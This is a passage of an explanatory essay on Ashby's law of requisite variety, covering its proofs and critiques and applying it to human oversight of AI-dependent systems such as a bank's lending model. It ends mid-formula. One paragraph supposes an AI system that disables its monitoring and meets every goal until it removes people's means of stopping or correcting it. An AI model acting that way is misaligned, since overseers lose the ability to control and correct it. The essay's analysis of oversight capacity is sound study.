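# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the oversight of AI-dependent systems

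## What Ashby's law says and what it proves

Ashby's law of requisite variety is a theorem of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. It sets a limit on regulation, which means keeping a quantity within bounds despite disturbances. To hold an outcome perfectly steady, a regulator needs a distinct response for each disturbance that requires one. If it has fewer responses, some disturbances will affect the outcome, however skilled or well-intentioned the regulator is.

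The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law in 1956. Management theorists applied it to organisations, and it has since appeared in the literature on artificial intelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety as one of four things a person or group needs to be in control. The other three are the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and sufficient agreement between the goals of the whole and those of its parts. Supervisors of an AI-dependent system can use the law to ask whether supervision could succeed at all before asking how well they do it.

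Ashby (1903–1972) took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, studied medicine in London and then spent three decades in psychiatric posts, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903–1972*. His work on cybernetics began as a private interest. The British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016) describes a journal that he started as a student in 1928 and kept until three months before his death, filling more than 7,000 pages. In March 1948 he and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, finished the Homeostat, a machine meant to reproduce the adaptive behaviour of a brain, which newspapers called "the Robot Brain". The law comes from chapter 11 of his second book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

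### Regulation and its parts

Ashby came to regulation through biology. An animal stays alive only while certain quantities, such as its blood volume, remain within limits. He called these quantities the essential variables, E, and wrote η for the acceptable set, the values of E that the animal can tolerate. A disturbance, D, is an event that would drive E out of the acceptable set if nothing responded to it. The regulator, R, is whatever responds. A thermostat, a nervous system and a person at a control desk are all regulators in this sense, which has nothing to do with government agencies. The table, T, lists the outcome of each pairing of a disturbance with a response. Ashby described T as "the hard external world", the facts that a regulator has to take as they are.

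One of Ashby's examples is a heated water-bath. Its essential variable is the temperature, the acceptable set runs from about 36 to 37°C, and the disturbances include cold draughts and cold objects dropped in. In an aircraft on automatic pilot, the essential variables are yaw, pitch and roll, and the disturbances include gusts and passengers walking about.

On this account, good regulation blocks information about disturbances. Suppose a buyer tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. One record fluctuates, and the buyer could work out from it when the cold objects went in. The better bath's record is nearly flat and gives no hint of what happened. Similarly, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether the air outside is rough.

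A regulator can block disturbances passively, as a tortoise's shell does when it reduces many kinds of bite and blow to the same negligible pressure on the tissue inside. It can also block them actively, like a fencer without armour who watches the opponent and parries each thrust with a fitting counter-move. Ashby's law mainly concerns active defence, and passive defence is added later as a correction term.

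### The game

To find the limit on active regulation, Ashby set biology aside and described a game between two players, D and R. Both can see a table. D moves first by choosing a row. R, who knows which row D has chosen, replies by choosing a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is the target letter. The first table has three rows and three columns:

| D's move | α | β | γ |
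|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the target is a, R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b every time, or c. R has complete control of the outcome, but only because R sees D's move before choosing a column; otherwise R would win only by luck.

Most tables are less kind, and Ashby wanted a general statement. He first excluded the tables that make R's task too easy. If a column contains the same outcome twice, R can meet two different disturbances with one and the same move. So he required that no column contain a repeated outcome, which means that whenever D changes move, R has to change move too or accept a different result. Here is his example, with nine disturbances and three responses, and with the columns reordered so that the letter k runs diagonally through the first three rows:

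| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

The theorem concerns variety, Ashby's word for the number of distinguishable items in a set. D has a variety of nine here and R a variety of three. R picks a strategy, one reply for each row, and D then plays every row at least once. Ashby proved that if a table has r rows and c columns, and no outcome repeats within a column, any strategy R picks will produce at least r/c different outcomes. In this case the minimum is 9/3, or three.

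The proof is by counting. No column contains the same outcome twice, so each outcome occurs at most c times in the table, and R can use it to answer at most c of D's moves. With n different outcomes, R can therefore answer at most n × c moves. R has to answer all r of them, so n × c ≥ r, and n cannot be smaller than r/c. Ashby made the same point row by row. If the table has three columns, R can get outcome k in row 1 from α, in row 2 from β and in row 3 from γ. No column then has another k, so the outcome in row 4 must be different.

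Three is only a lower bound, and R cannot reach it in this table. Rows 4 and 5 each require a separate outcome, because row 4 contains only b, row 5 contains only c and q, and none of these letters appears in any other row. Among the remaining seven rows, k appears in three and every other letter in at most two, so R needs at least three more outcomes. Three are enough if R uses k for rows 1 to 3, h for rows 6 and 9, and j for rows 7 and 8. The fewest outcomes R can achieve is therefore five.

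Ashby summarized the general pattern as "variety can destroy variety". If R always makes the same move, the outcomes vary as much as D's moves do. With two moves, R can at best cut the variety of outcomes to half of D's, and with three, to a third. Only more moves for R can lower this minimum further.

### Logarithms, entropy and buffering

Variety is often easier to handle as a logarithm to base 2, in which case its unit is the bit: eight possibilities make three bits. Division then turns into subtraction, and the law takes its best-known form:

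V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(E) is the variety of the outcomes. The nine disturbances have 3.17 bits of variety and the three responses have 1.58, so the outcomes must have at least 1.58 bits, or three letters. R can keep the outcome the same against every disturbance, with V(E) at zero, only if it has at least as much variety as D.

Entropy weights disturbances by how likely they are, while a simple count treats one that comes every hour the same as one that comes once a decade. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced this measure of uncertainty in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). One of his examples is a source that emits four letters with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with two bits for four equally likely letters, because the next letter is easier to guess.

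Ashby derived the law again in these terms to show that it did not depend on drawing up a table. H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about R's move when D's is known. The ban on repeats within a column becomes the condition H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that when R's move is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The derivation then takes four steps.

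1. The joint uncertainty of D and R is the same whichever one counts first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the condition, H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R). Putting it in the other's place gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. The right-hand side is the joint entropy of R and E, which can never exceed H(R) + H(E).
4. Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

If D's move fully determines R's, H(R|D) is zero and the result is H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), the same subtraction as before. The simple slogan leaves out H(R|D), which matters when R's moves are not fully determined by D's. A regulator that acts at random, regardless of the disturbance, can have plenty of variety, but H(R|D) then equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the lower bound on H(E) stays at H(D). R can reduce H(E) below H(D) by at most H(R) − H(R|D), the amount of information that R's moves carry about D's.

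The entropy form also has a weakness that the counting form lacks. Entropy is an average, so an outcome that is nearly always the same has low entropy even if the rare exception is a catastrophe.

Both forms so far assume that an idle regulator lets all of D's variety through. Often it does not, since the world itself absorbs some. Ashby therefore relaxed the ban on repeats and let each outcome occur up to k times in a column. One outcome can now answer k × c rows, and the same count as before gives

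V(E) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R)

with a matching entropy version, H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R). This is where the tortoise's shell belongs. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, treats K as the constant reduction that comes from buffering and includes it in the standard statement of the law. The effect can be large. If every outcome may occur three times in a column, nine disturbances and three responses no longer rule out perfect regulation, because 9/(3 × 3) is one.

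### The regulator as a channel

Shannon had proved something very similar about noise on a communication line. In his Theorem 10, a sender transmits a message over a noisy line, and an observer who can see both the original and the garbled copy sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel. Suitable coding can repair all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if that channel's capacity is at least H(x|y), but no coding can do so if the capacity is lower. H(x|y), which Shannon called the equivocation, is the uncertainty about the original that remains after one has seen the garbled copy.

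In his example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred, which makes ten errors a second on average. The equivocation is 0.081 bits per digit, so the correction channel has to carry about 81 bits a second. Ten bits a second would not be enough, because the receiver does not know where the errors are and the correction channel has to supply that information too.

The proof that a smaller channel must fail rests on the inequality H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z), where z is the correction signal. The remaining error is at least the original error minus what the corrector can supply, and Ashby's law has the same form. Ashby equated Shannon's noise with the disturbance and Shannon's correction channel with the regulator, and he gave the message an entropy of zero because the aim is to keep the outcome constant. He wrote in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the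 Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991, a reprint of a 1958 paper) that he saw the connection only after he had found the law. Ryan (2008) goes further in *What is a Systems Approach?* and describes the law as a restatement of Shannon's theorem.

This leads to the version of the law that matters most for supervision, which is that the capacity of a regulator R, in Ashby's words, "cannot exceed R's capacity as a channel of communication". Channel capacity is the most information that something can pass on in a given time. Shannon defined it as the maximum of H(x) − H(x|y) over all possible sources. A regulator acts as a channel between the disturbance D and the world, taking in D and sending out a response. It can subtract from the disturbance only the information its responses carry about D, and that information is limited by its channel capacity.

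A regulator can therefore fail even with a full set of responses. A helmsman with fifty rudder positions cannot use them to regulate anything if fog blocks his view. One of Ashby's exercises describes an insect that faces ten separate dangers, each of which may or may not be present in a given second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each able to carry twenty bits a second. The dangers amount to at most ten bits a second and the nerve can carry 2,000, so it has more than enough capacity to transmit them. The calculation does not show whether the insect can fly away in time.

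### Which disturbances count

A popular version of the law is much stricter than the theorem. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), for example, states that the controller of a complex system has to be "at least as complex as the system it attempts to control". If Ashby had proved that, nobody could oversee a power station or drive a car. A skidding car is an extremely complicated physical object, but in Ashby's exercise on skidding, the disturbance has two values, tail moving left and tail moving right, and the driver has two responses.

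Disturbances enter the count only as far as they need different answers. Another of his tables, with five disturbances and four responses, makes the point well (the columns are again in a different order from his):

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | a |
| 2 | a | d | a | d |
| 3 | a | a | d | a |
| 4 | a | b | d | b |
| 5 | b | a | d | d |

If a is the only acceptable outcome, R can play α against the first four disturbances and β against the fifth, and never needs the other two columns. Two responses are then enough to hold the outcome constant against five disturbances. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, and the α column contains a four times. If D never played 5, R could play α every time without watching D. If the target is b, R loses whenever D plays 2 or 3, and if the target is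 c, R cannot win at all, even with four columns to choose from.

Ashby illustrated the same idea with an exercise about a butler who expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits Mr A and Mr C, and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough to cover all three possible guests. The whisky adds to the butler's variety, but none of the guests drinks it.

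*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) builds this way of counting into its definitions. The environment, Y, consists only of states that require different behaviour from the system, X, so two states that can share a response count as one. If X responds differently to each state of Y, its response identifies the state, so H(Y|X) = 0 and therefore H(X) ≥ H(Y). In a footnote, Ryan calls this way of counting disturbances the key assumption that any real application of the law has to satisfy. That seems right, because an estimate of variety that counts everything an overseen system could do, without grouping behaviours that need the same response, can be almost arbitrarily too high.

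The size of the acceptable set matters as well. If nine disturbances share no answers and only one outcome will do, R needs nine moves. If three outcomes will do, three moves may be enough. Writing V(η) for the variety of the acceptable set, the requirement on the regulator is

V(R) ≥ V(D) − V(η) − log k

In the three-by-three table, a player who accepts either a or b can give up γ, because α answers moves 1 and 2 and β answers move 3. The people who have to live with b should decide whether it is acceptable, since the arithmetic cannot determine that.

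Principia Cybernetica objects on similar grounds to the strong version, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. This rule leaves out K and so "does not hold in general". Its example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. The example is a good argument against the strong version but doesn't contradict the theorem, because many dangers have the same remedy, which is to go somewhere else.

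### A necessary condition

Meeting the requirement does not guarantee success. In the nine-row table, R has enough variety for three outcomes but can do no better than five. Readers of Ashby often miss this distinction. Principia Cybernetica introduces the law by saying that a larger variety of actions enables a control system to compensate for a larger variety of disturbances, and concludes that one should always try to maximise internal variety. But if the nine-row table gains a fourth column of nine different letters that occur nowhere else, R has another move and its best score is still five. Extra variety lowers the minimum number of outcomes the law allows, but whether R can get any closer to that minimum depends on what the new moves do.

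Ryan makes the same mistake in algebraic form, reversing the inequality to V(O) ≤ V(D) − V(R), where O stands for the outcomes. Ryan then infers that a regulator with more variety than the disturbances counters them perfectly. Under the reversed formula, enough variety in the regulator would guarantee successful regulation.

A regulator also has to know which response fits which disturbance. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, from Principia Cybernetica, treats this as a separate law and describes the simplest form of such knowledge as a mapping from each perceived disturbance to the action that suppresses it. The variety of outcomes is also a poor measure of whether they are good. Ashby counts outcomes in his proof without considering the target, so a faulty water-bath that boils every day, whatever anyone drops into it, has an outcome variety of one even though it misses its target temperature.

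Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in operation. Their example is a heating system that is powerful enough for a blizzard but configured never to run at full power. They also describe a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, a fault that more heating capacity could not fix. They hold that Ashby's law applies to effective variety. The theorem supports this, because R's strategy consists of the moves R actually makes. A list of an overseer's formal powers therefore gives only an upper limit on its effective variety.

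*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) describes Ashby's law as limited because it does not distinguish large disturbances from small ones, although a large disturbance needs a large-scale response. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam turn this into a stricter condition. They divide the system into components, assign each one a part of the environment, and require each to match its part. Thermostats in two rooms, for example, must be able to act independently if the rooms' heating needs are independent. A single national education policy will fail towns whose schools have different needs, while a separate trade policy for each city will fail because trade policy needs coordination across cities. In their formalism, a system that matches its environment must have at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale. This involves a trade-off, because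 parts that act together to produce a large response lose some of their freedom to act separately. An army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings demand and still be unable to move a large object until the ants coordinate.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam state that a measure of this kind can prove that a system cannot match its environment, but not that it does. A regulator that fails Ashby's test is certain to let some disturbance through, but one that passes may also do so.

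### The charge of tautology

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that Ashby's concept is "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law. Dewhurst wrote that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook options when they design controllers. On this view, requisite variety is one strategy among others, suited to certain situations.

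Ashby had granted the logical part of this 35 years earlier. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it describes how one can arrange letters in a rectangle. He compared it with the "theorem" that four objects can form a square and three cannot. No new circuit or element could overturn it. He also admitted that the law hardly needs stating in simple cases. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in exposure and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He thought the quantitative form was useful for systems too large for intuition.

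So the two agree on what kind of statement the law is but disagree about its use. Phenomena cannot contradict a theorem, but they can show that its conditions do not hold, as the bacterium does. Dewhurst's stronger point is the warning about missed options. A designer who remembers only that variety destroys variety will keep adding responses and may never consider a thicker shell or a wider tolerance. Ashby's fuller formula includes both options, the shell as K and the tolerance as the acceptable set, but the slogan people quote omits them.

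In Psych Web's *Tautology* (2017), the psychologist Russ Dewey recalls that he first considered the law comparable to the remark that flexible people bend better. He changed his mind after reading that tropical forests with many plant species withstand many kinds of pest. This is a weak defence of the law, because the forest finding is an empirical result about plants and pests, and the theorem would be equally true if ecologists had found the reverse.

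Applying the law to a real case requires facts that no proof can supply. An analyst has to establish what the disturbances are, which of them need different responses, how much the surroundings absorb without the regulator's help, and how many responses the regulator will use in practice. The analyst also has to check that the regulator learns of a disturbance before it must act, as R does in the game, and that the table does not change between moves. Ashby wrote that experiments "can only provide such tables".

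Ashby himself applied the law boldly to Hitler's control over Germany. This control was commonly said to be total, he wrote, but by the law Hitler's power of regulation came to "just 1 man-power, and no more". Ashby added that the future would have to test whether this was true. The subtraction needs no testing, but the premise that one man's eyes and orders were the only channel could be false, because a dictator also has ministries and police forces that gather information and respond to it on his behalf.

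## Deciding what must be kept steady and what disturbs it

An analyst applying Ashby's law to an AI-dependent system has to begin by naming the essential variables and their limits. Ashby wrote in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that before anyone can discuss regulation, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". A cat, for example, has to keep dry, while a fish has to keep wet. The theory cannot supply these requirements, and Ashby assumed throughout the book that "outside considerations" had already settled them.

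Even defining survival involves some choice. In Ashby's example of a mouse escaping from a cat, the mouse may lose an ear and still count as having survived, because people have decided, for practical reasons, which states to call a living mouse. The choice is harder in an AI-dependent system because the people affected want different things. When a bank uses AI for lending, its shareholders want loan losses to stay low, applicants who could repay want to be accepted, and a public authority may want similar applicants to be treated alike. The bank's staff might keep losses within their limit but fail at the other two aims, so anyone judging their oversight has to specify which variable they are judging and who wants it kept steady.

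Ashby's diagram of control separates the controller, C, who sets the target, from the regulator, R, which has to obey. If R regulates perfectly, C gets whatever outcome C chooses, despite all disturbances. A good regulator therefore serves whoever sets its target, which matters when the regulator is an AI system.

The limits must also specify a period. A bank that must keep its losses below 3% over a year can tolerate a bad month, and its staff have months to respond. If the limit applies to each month, the set of acceptable outcomes is smaller and the staff must react sooner.

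### Drawing the boundary

The analyst must next separate D, the source of the disturbances, from T, the process that turns a disturbance and a response into an outcome. Ashby warned that in a very large system one can often draw this line in several equally satisfactory ways. He mentioned a herd of cattle, in which the parts of one animal are much more tightly connected than the animals are to each other. Whichever part of such a system one calls T, the main disturbances often come from neighbouring parts that T could just as reasonably have included. The choice sometimes makes no significant difference to the conclusions, but without some boundary "no definite statement can be made".

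The choice can be harmless because moving a component across the line does not remove its variety. Ashby counted any uncertainty about the initial state of T's parts as part of D. A bank that does not know which version of a supplier's model is running has to count that uncertainty whether it treats the model as part of its own process or as an outside influence. Leaving the model out would change the result.

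In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of an automated factory line where human inspectors check the products and reject the bad ones. One can draw the system's boundary around the line alone, with the inspectors as a separate system that corrects its mistakes, or around the line and the inspectors together. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to management, but say it is more than a matter of notation because it can affect how people manage the line.

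The choice of boundary also affects what counts as a failure. If the boundary includes only the machine, every defective product that leaves it is a failure, but if the inspectors are included too, only the defective products that get past them are. Either boundary works if the analyst keeps to it. An analyst who switches halfway may count the inspectors twice, once as part of a process that absorbs most disturbances by itself and again as a regulator with more responses than it needs.

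A boundary can become wrong when people start using a system differently. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that deals with a fault by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This assumes somebody is there to notice. If the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside, the car behaves as before but no longer has the passenger who was part of its regulator.

### Three places for an AI system

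An AI system can be a source of disturbance, part of the process that people are trying to regulate, or the regulator itself. Whether the same overseers are adequate can depend on its role. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a day and has ten credit officers, who together can examine 200 of them.

AI can be a source of disturbance, as when applicants use it to forge payslips. The bank may face thousands of different forgeries, but it doesn't necessarily need a different response to each. If it takes every applicant's income directly from the tax office, that one measure defeats them all. The bank can then pass Ashby's test against a very large number of forgeries without any officer having to tell a good forgery from a genuine payslip.

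*AI as part of the process.* The bank's own model now decides on the applications, and the ten officers supervise it. If the essential variable is the number of creditworthy people refused, the officers will struggle to control it, because they can review only one application in ten. Unless they have some way to identify suspicious refusals, they will never see about nine in ten of the wrongful ones. If the essential variable is the year's loan losses, the officers may do well, because they can raise the score the model requires and so affect every application at once.

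When the AI model is the regulator, it monitors the bank's losses and adjusts the required score itself. Ashby's test then applies first to the model, which needs enough information and enough responses to keep losses within their limit. For the officers, the disturbance is a failure of the model, and they might respond by correcting its data, restoring an earlier version or going back to manual lending. Ten people could manage this, even though they could never read 2,000 applications a day. But they need a way to detect failures without relying on the model, since a faulty model's reports may show no problem.

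A bank may face all three situations at once. "Ten people oversee our AI" then covers three different tasks, and those ten officers may be able to do only one or two of them.

Chin and colleagues describe real cases of AI as a disturbance. Courts now face fake evidence that AI makes easy to produce but that still takes a lot of work to check, and low-quality AI-generated papers have overwhelmed the moderation of scientific archives. Other people can cause such disturbances by using AI to send an institution more than it can handle, even if no AI system escapes supervision.

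### Controlling the AI, or controlling what matters

This is why Chin and colleagues define control without mentioning AI. Being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of them, much like Ashby's acceptable set. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner was not in control of winning, because nobody can do it reliably.

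Their four conditions (goal-setting, a working control loop, requisite variety, and agreement between the goals of the whole and its parts) follow from this definition. Goal-setting includes the ability to change goals. A traveller who refuses to leave a blocked road may miss a flight and lose the holiday, when a different route or a later flight would have saved it. Agreement matters because a part can be in control when the whole is not. A driver who steals a delivery company's truck has full control of the truck, but the company has lost control of its deliveries.

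Which of the four conditions failed is often debatable, so they are more useful as a list of questions than as a way of sorting accidents. The space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. Chin and colleagues note that one can call this insufficient variety, since the seal could not cope with the cold, or a conflict of goals, since NASA's wish to launch quickly worked against its wish to launch safely.

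A system's effective variety can fall far short of its intrinsic variety. Chin and colleagues mention the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. It had the aircraft, but its effective variety at that hour was zero. Credit officers who are allowed to overrule a model but never do are in the same position.

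Trying to keep the parts of an organisation in agreement can also reduce effective variety. If a delivery company gives its drivers less discretion, they have fewer ways to work against it but also fewer ways to deal with a closed road. A bank that forbids its officers to overrule the model will get more consistent decisions but lose one way to respond to the model's mistakes.

Many other definitions of loss of control concern the AI itself. Somani and colleagues (2025), quoted by Chin and colleagues, describe it as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. On the goal-based account, people don't need to constrain the AI in this way if they still get what they care about, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep.

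For the bank, the goal-based definition works better. A lending model can stay within its permissions and still refuse the wrong people, which would not count as a loss of control under a definition based on constraining AI. But the goal-based definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control, so a public authority would still have to decide which losses are serious enough to act on.

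A greater difficulty with the shepherd comparison is that sheep do not plan, whereas an AI system might. Unless the AI goes on behaving as it has, past success does not show that people can reliably achieve their goals. A system able to disable its monitoring could meet every goal people set until it took away their means of responding. For such a system, people's ability to stop or correct it should count as an essential variable, with its own limits. Definitions centred on constraint are useful here because they specify this variable, on which the overseer's other responses depend, but they do not specify the other essential variables.

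### Oversight, control and looking back

Manheim and Homewood divide the supervision of AI differently, by when it happens and at what level. Control is operational and takes place before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. Examples are a programmed limit and a person who can stop the system in time. Oversight concerns policy and governance, or reviews what has already happened. It often works by detecting failures, correcting them or giving managers a reason to avoid them.

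Manheim and Homewood argue that preventive oversight always needs control to work. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find weaknesses, helps only if someone fixes those weaknesses. An alarm that detects unusual behaviour is useful only if the person it alerts can intervene. Control in this sense is close to Ashby's regulation. In his game, R sees D's move and replies before there is an outcome, which a reviewer who only reads the records afterwards cannot do.

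A thermostat also acts after the event. It cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask, and responds only when the water begins to cool. Ashby called this an error-controlled regulator and stated that it can never be perfect. In the strict version of his game, it achieves nothing. Suppose two different disturbances led to the same outcome. R's move depends only on the outcome, so R would make the same move both times, and the column for that move would contain the same outcome twice, which the table does not allow. Every disturbance must therefore produce a different outcome, just as if R had done nothing.

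Ashby also explained the result in terms of information. R receives information about the disturbance only through its effect on the essential variable, so the steadier R keeps that variable, the less information R receives. Real thermostats work because temperature changes gradually. The water cools a little before it leaves the acceptable range, and this small error gives the heater enough information to prevent a large one.

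A reviewer who looks at past results can regulate in the same way if small errors come before large ones and somebody can act on them in time. If the bank must limit its losses over a year, a review of January's defaults can lead to stricter lending in February. The same review does not help a family that could not buy a house in January because the bank wrongly refused it a loan. Whether the reviewer regulates therefore depends on the essential variable and the period over which it must be kept within limits, as well as on when the review takes place.

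Manheim and Homewood point out that some errors can also be undone easily. Banks, for example, can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment after the money has moved. When an error can't be undone, they say that reviewing it can still give managers an incentive to reduce risks, help them avoid repeating the failure, and warn other companies. Many audits serve these worthwhile purposes but don't change the outcome of the case under review.

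Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the bank's reviewers examine 10% of refusals, recognise half of the wrongful ones among them and reverse 80% of those, they correct 4% of all wrongful refusals. Manheim and Homewood consider detection fundamental. A second reviewer may catch what the first overlooked, but more reviewers won't help if none understands the kind of failure involved.

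### Variables that are easy to measure, and variables nobody senses

Analysts can easily end up choosing an essential variable just because figures for it already exist. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for delivering all their parcels but counts a delivery whenever a driver scans a barcode at the right address. A driver could scan a parcel and keep it, and the company would still count it as delivered. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of additional accounts customers opened, and staff opened fake ones.

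The measure can mislead even when nobody cheats. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for its human staff. According to Chin and colleagues, service then became much worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna went back to hiring people. The company had taken speed on routine queries as evidence about its service as a whole.

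Variables missing from the list because nobody measures them are harder to notice. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut. Elderly passengers are less likely to use the app and hardly appear in the data, so the company may cut routes they need and see no sign of harm. More data from the same app would not help, because the same people would still be missing.

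Lending has a blind spot of this kind. A bank's accounts record every default, but they cannot show that a refusal was a mistake, because the refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. A model that becomes too strict will even lower the default rate. Manheim and Homewood warn that feedback can mask errors in this way and cite predictive policing, where officers sent to districts with many recorded crimes go on to record more crimes there. The bank could learn about these mistakes by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

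In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the Netherlands used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag "high-risk" applicants. The system discriminated against certain groups, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Chin and colleagues treat this as a case of misaligned goals. It also shows the danger of omitting an essential variable, because an overseer who counted only suspected frauds could have thought the system was working well. For each variable, an analyst can ask who would be the first to know if it left its limits. If only the people harmed would know at first, the overseer needs a way to hear from them in time to respond, such as complaints or appeals.

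## Calculating whether an overseer can keep up

An overseer who learns of a disturbance in time must still take in the details, choose a response and carry it out before too many other disturbances arrive. Ashby's law becomes a usable test of this when the same unit, such as bits per day, is used for both the variety of disturbances that need different responses and the overseer's capacity to sense, decide and act.

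### The general and the ship

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* contains an exercise about a general who faces an army of ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of 10⁶ bits a day. (Electronic text of the book can lose the superscript and show 106, which would make the exercise trivial.) The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day in a code that carries two bits per letter. The enemy can therefore generate ten million bits a day, while the signallers can carry

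10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits

This is less than 6% of what complete regulation would take. Ashby then supposed that the general had complete intelligence about the enemy and asked whether the general's orders would be sufficient. The general can dictate 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits, which is 3.6% of the enemy's variety. Information has to pass through the signallers and then through the orders, so the orders, as the narrower channel, limit the whole system, and hiring more signallers would not help.

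Complete regulation here means a separate response to every distinguishable manoeuvre. If the general needs only an hourly update on whether each division is attacking, holding or retreating, the requirement falls to about 380 bits a day, which one signaller could send in just over three minutes.

Another of Ashby's exercises uses a record of successful control to work out a limit on the disturbances. A ship's telegraph, which sends orders from the bridge to the engine room, can set one of nine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to regulate the ship fully, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that need different responses normally amount to at most 6.3 bits a second. An overseer with a long record of success can estimate past disturbances in the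 same way, but the estimate no longer holds if the system speeds up or moves into new conditions.

### How much a person can handle

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English carries only about one bit per character because it is so predictable. Their other estimates include about 5 bits a second for choosing quickly between signals in a laboratory, 13 for listening to English and 28 to 45 for reading it. Ashby's general dictates at 8.3 bits a second, which is consistent with these estimates.

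*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the figure as contested and puts the serial stage of human thought at tens of bits a second. A difference of this size would not make up the general's shortfall, which is a factor of 28. A more serious problem is that these measurements come mostly from practised people doing tasks with a clear right answer. Zheng and Meister note that typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters, and a log of computer commands may be more like random characters than ordinary prose. Reviewers can also put out much less information than they take in, since someone who can only approve or reject a request conveys at most one bit per decision.

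Managers seldom know how many bits a job contains, but they can measure time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the requirement as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a given period (a count, unlike the V in Ashby's formula), L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. Counting items alone can badly mislead. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. Naito divides L into working out what kind of statement one is looking at, judging it, and acting on the judgement, which roughly matches sensing, deciding and acting. A more accurate AI system may make the judging easier, but it does not shorten the work of acting on whatever the reviewers accept.

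The inequality can also be used to estimate how long a solution will last. Naito proves that if the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year while an institution's capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed the capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the capacity postpones that moment by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate has a much larger effect. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and the proof does not apply if capacity can grow by at least the same percentage as the load.

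### What a bit of information can achieve

Reading helps an overseer only as far as it reduces uncertainty about the system. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what a controller can do with the information it gathers:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

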